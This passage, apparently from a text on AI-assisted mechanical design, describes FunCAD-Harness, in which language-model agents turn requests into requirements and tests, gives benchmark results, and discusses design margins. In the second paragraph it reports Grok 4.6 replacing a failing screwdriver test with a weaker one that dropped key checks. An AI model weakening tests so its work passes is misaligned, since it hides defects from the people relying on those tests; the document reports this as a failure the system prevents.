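All of these methods are easier to apply if someone has written down the requirements. *Can It Actually Work?* introduces FunCAD-Harness, a system in which language-model agents turn a short request for a mechanism into requirements and tests. One agent lists the required functions, the fixed constraints and the details left open, and proposes a test for each function. A second agent checks that the tests cover the request and can be run.

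The first agent then designs the mechanism, and the second adapts the tests to it but may not change the design. For example, a test of an alarm clock has to raise the weight in a weight-driven clock but wind the spring in a spring-driven one. A simulation runs all the tests, and a separate check looks for parts that collide. The first agent receives the failures with measurements and revises the design, which then goes through the full set of tests again.

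Repeating every test helps prevent the agent from losing requirements between revisions. When Grok 4.6 worked without the system, its test of a ratchet screwdriver under load failed for numerical reasons. The model replaced the test with a shorter one that no longer checked the drive or the return stroke. In a separate run with the full system, those checks stayed in place and showed that the screwdriver slipped backwards.

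The team tested the system on 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, locks and coin sorters. The table shows how many passed a separate final evaluation.

| What the agent had | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Full system, but only pass or fail results | 0 | 8 |
| Full system with measurements | 22 | 19 |

The third row shows how much a search can lose when its feedback is only pass or fail. GPT-6 Astra's zero is partly due to runs that ended early with unfinished work, but Grok's result also fell by more than half. In a run with measurements, the feedback showed that Fable 5.1's gripper held the object with 0 N on the second grip, instead of the required 10 N, because the object had tipped over after the first release. Fable 5.1 widened the contact pads and the support, and the second grip then reached 14.4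 N.

These results are weak evidence of how well agents derive requirements. The team supplied the requirements and test outlines for all 46 mechanisms. The agents wrote their own only for requests outside the benchmark, such as a machine for reaching a cup. The team printed and operated that machine. The final evaluation used the same test outlines as the full system, so passing showed only that a design met the written tests, which might be incomplete and did not cover production cost or regulations.

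Written requirements are useful even when incomplete, because people can correct them. Wilhelm and colleagues, for example, corrected the constraints that GPT-5.5 drafted for their robots.

### Leaving a margin

A constraint protects a quantity only if someone has specified it, and only up to the limit they set. Optimisers tend to produce designs right at that limit, so any error in simulation or manufacturing can put the finished part over it.

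In the invented example, suppose the error in the predicted moment is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.004. A section designed to have a moment of exactly 0.10 then has a 50% chance of exceeding what the tail can balance. If the engineer sets the limit in the search at 0.092, the chance falls to 2.3%. The engineer can use the multiplier to estimate the resulting loss of L/D in advance as $0.008\times500=4$ points. The exact loss is 4.2.

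A design usually sits at several limits at once, which raises the chance that it will break at least one. With five independent limits and a 2.3% chance of breaking each, that chance is about 11%. Engineers therefore need wider margins as the number of active limits grows, and they can use the multipliers to see which margins will reduce performance the most.
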